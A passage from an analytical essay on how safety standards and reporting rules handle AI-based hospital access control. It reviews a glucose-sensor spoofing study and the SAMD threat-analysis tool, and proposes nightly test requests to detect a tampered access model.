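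A hospital that applied DCB0160 properly would have a hazard log entry such as "nurse cannot open the drug cabinet", and its clinical safety officer would have to explain what the nurse does next. The entry would apply whether the cause was a crashed server or an intruder, which makes DCB0160 the best fit for the test case among the rules considered here.

The entry could still understate the risk. If the hospital listed a colleague's login and the next ward's cabinet as separate safeguards, it would miss that the same model controls both. In the earlier drug-cabinet example, the estimate would be a hundred times too low.

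It is also unclear whether DCB0129 covers the supplier. The standard concerns products that provide electronic information for health or social care, and a company that sells the same login service to banks could argue that its product only checks identity. The hospital can still include the service in its own safety case, but it may struggle to get the technical details it needs. No outside regulator has to approve the safety case before the system goes live. NHS England has been reviewing both standards.

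### What a glucose monitor shows about connected systems

A safety case depends on identifying how the system could fail. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* that the usual methods missed attacks that arrive through connected equipment. They examined 20 AI-based medical devices authorised by the FDA and found that many manufacturers described no security assessment or considered only their own software.

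The main example was an app that predicts a diabetic patient's blood sugar and suggests an insulin dose. The app receives readings over Bluetooth from a sensor that another company may have made. An attacker who changes those readings could make normal or low blood sugar look high, and the patient might then take a dangerous amount of insulin.

The team tested this on eight weeks of data from six patients, using a public prediction model because the commercial app's model was secret. The simulated attacker could alter only the sensor readings and did not know how the model worked, but could read other information on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses.

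| True blood sugar | Wrongly predicted as high, fasting | Wrongly predicted as high, after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67% to 100% | 44% to 98% |
| Low | 72% to 100% | 28% to 100% |

The ranges run from the most resistant patient to the least. The attacker replaced the true readings with values that were already in the high range, so a simple formula, or a doctor reading the screen, would probably have been fooled too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unprotected inputs than about a weakness specific to machine learning. It tested only the prediction and did not calculate an insulin dose.

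The criticism of risk assessment is more useful for hospitals. Failure modes and effects analysis is a long-established engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that it can identify a faulty sensor but does not trace the false reading through the model to the patient. Microsoft's STRIDE method sorts threats into six types, but every way of altering the reading would fall under one of them, "tampering". Another Microsoft method, DREAD, rates each threat but does not show how a weakness in one part endangers the whole system.

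CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, can give a loss of service the same score in a medical system as on a website, even though a loss of service in hospital access control may injure a patient. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but this requires someone who knows enough about the ward.

Elnawawy and colleagues also found that the FDA's guidance focused on links between devices and IT networks, and so missed physical interference with a sensor. Their finding applies to the 2014 guidance, which the FDA has since replaced.

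### SAMD and the search for false data

Several of the same researchers have since built a tool to trace these attacks. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method called STPA-Sec, in which an analyst lists the losses to prevent, the conditions that could lead to them, and the commands the system gives. The analyst then works out when each command would be unsafe and what limits would prevent that.

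SAMD automates the later steps. It takes a diagram of the medical system and extracts the technologies named in the product documents, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system. It then looks up the ten most recent known flaws for each technology. A large language model selects the flaws that could let someone feed false data to the medical model, and describes how an attack could proceed and what it could do to the patient.

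The team tried it on five FDA-cleared products, none of which controls access: an insulin dosing app, software that measures bone density, a diabetic eye disease detector, an embryo assessment program and a camera system that measures pulse and breathing.

SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents. Of 165 known flaws, it selected 57 as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those, or 63%. They also checked 22 of the 108 flaws it had rejected and found no mistakes, but that sample is too small to rule out about a dozen relevant flaws it had missed among the 108.

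The reported 95.3% accuracy for the attack descriptions is an average across the five products. Accuracy was only 76.5% for the eye-disease detector, which accounted for nearly half of the descriptions. Across all 36 descriptions, about 32 (89%) were correct. Two other language models judged whether the descriptions were correct, and nobody carried out the attacks. The longest analysis took just over three minutes, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Most of this work used GPT-4o, so a current model might do better.

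### Would the method work for access control?

The underlying method should carry over well, because it treats a command as potentially unsafe both when a system gives it and when it does not. An access model's "unlock" command is unsafe if it admits a thief or comes too late for a nurse with an urgent need.

An analyst would then trace everything that influences the command. In the test case, this includes the model's stored parameters, the staff rota, the list of patients on each ward, the record of past logins and the clock. An intruder who could edit the rota might make the model refuse the night nurses by listing them as off duty, without altering the model itself. An assessment of each part alone might miss this and rate the rota as a minor administrative system.

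SAMD would need changes. It looks for false data entering a model in use, so it would not cover parameters that an intruder had already altered. It also instructs the language model to reject flaws that only make a component unavailable. Cutting off an access model's connection to the rota could be enough to lock people out, yet SAMD would discard the flaw that made this possible.

The tool also rejects flaws that only reveal information, although according to the glucose study, such flaws can help an attacker choose more convincing false data. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review, and in a hospital, the reviewers should include someone who works nights.

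### Do general duties already cover both errors?

Privacy rules do concentrate on wrongful grants, and this is clearest in what a hospital has to report.

| Rule | A stranger is wrongly admitted to a record | A night nurse is wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | The hospital normally has to tell the patient within 60 days | No duty to tell the patient |
| FDA malfunction reports | Not normally relevant | The cabinet maker reports within 30 days if a repeat could kill or seriously injure someone. The login supplier probably has no duty |
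| EU and UK data protection law | The hospital tells the regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The same, if the refusal counts as a loss of access to personal data |
| NIS2 | The hospital gives an early warning within 24 hours if the incident is significant | The same |

There is a good argument that existing rules are enough. HIPAA already requires that all staff have appropriate access, and hospitals that treat Medicare patients must keep medical records accessible. European data protection regulators count even a temporary loss of access as a possible breach, and their guidance uses a hospital's patient data as an example. A hospital also has a general duty of care, so a patient injured by a wrongful refusal of access could sue. Rules specific to access models might go out of date quickly and could distract hospitals from ordinary login failures, which are far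 more common.

The argument is convincing for records but weaker for drugs, at least in the United States, because HIPAA protects information and the duties the FDA imposes fall mainly on the drug cabinet's manufacturer. It also depends on somebody recognising the problem. A patient can complain to a regulator if she learns that a stranger read her record, but she is unlikely to know that her painkiller came late because a model denied the nurse access.

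The main gap is therefore the lack of a test rather than the lack of a duty. A hospital could fill much of this gap by having software make 100 harmless access requests every night, using test accounts, a dummy patient record and an empty drawer. A healthy model that refuses 1% of requests would refuse about one of the 100, while the tampered model would refuse about ten. This works only if the test accounts resemble those of nurses working away from their usual ward, because the tampered model will grant every request if the accounts all look like those of day staff on their own wards.
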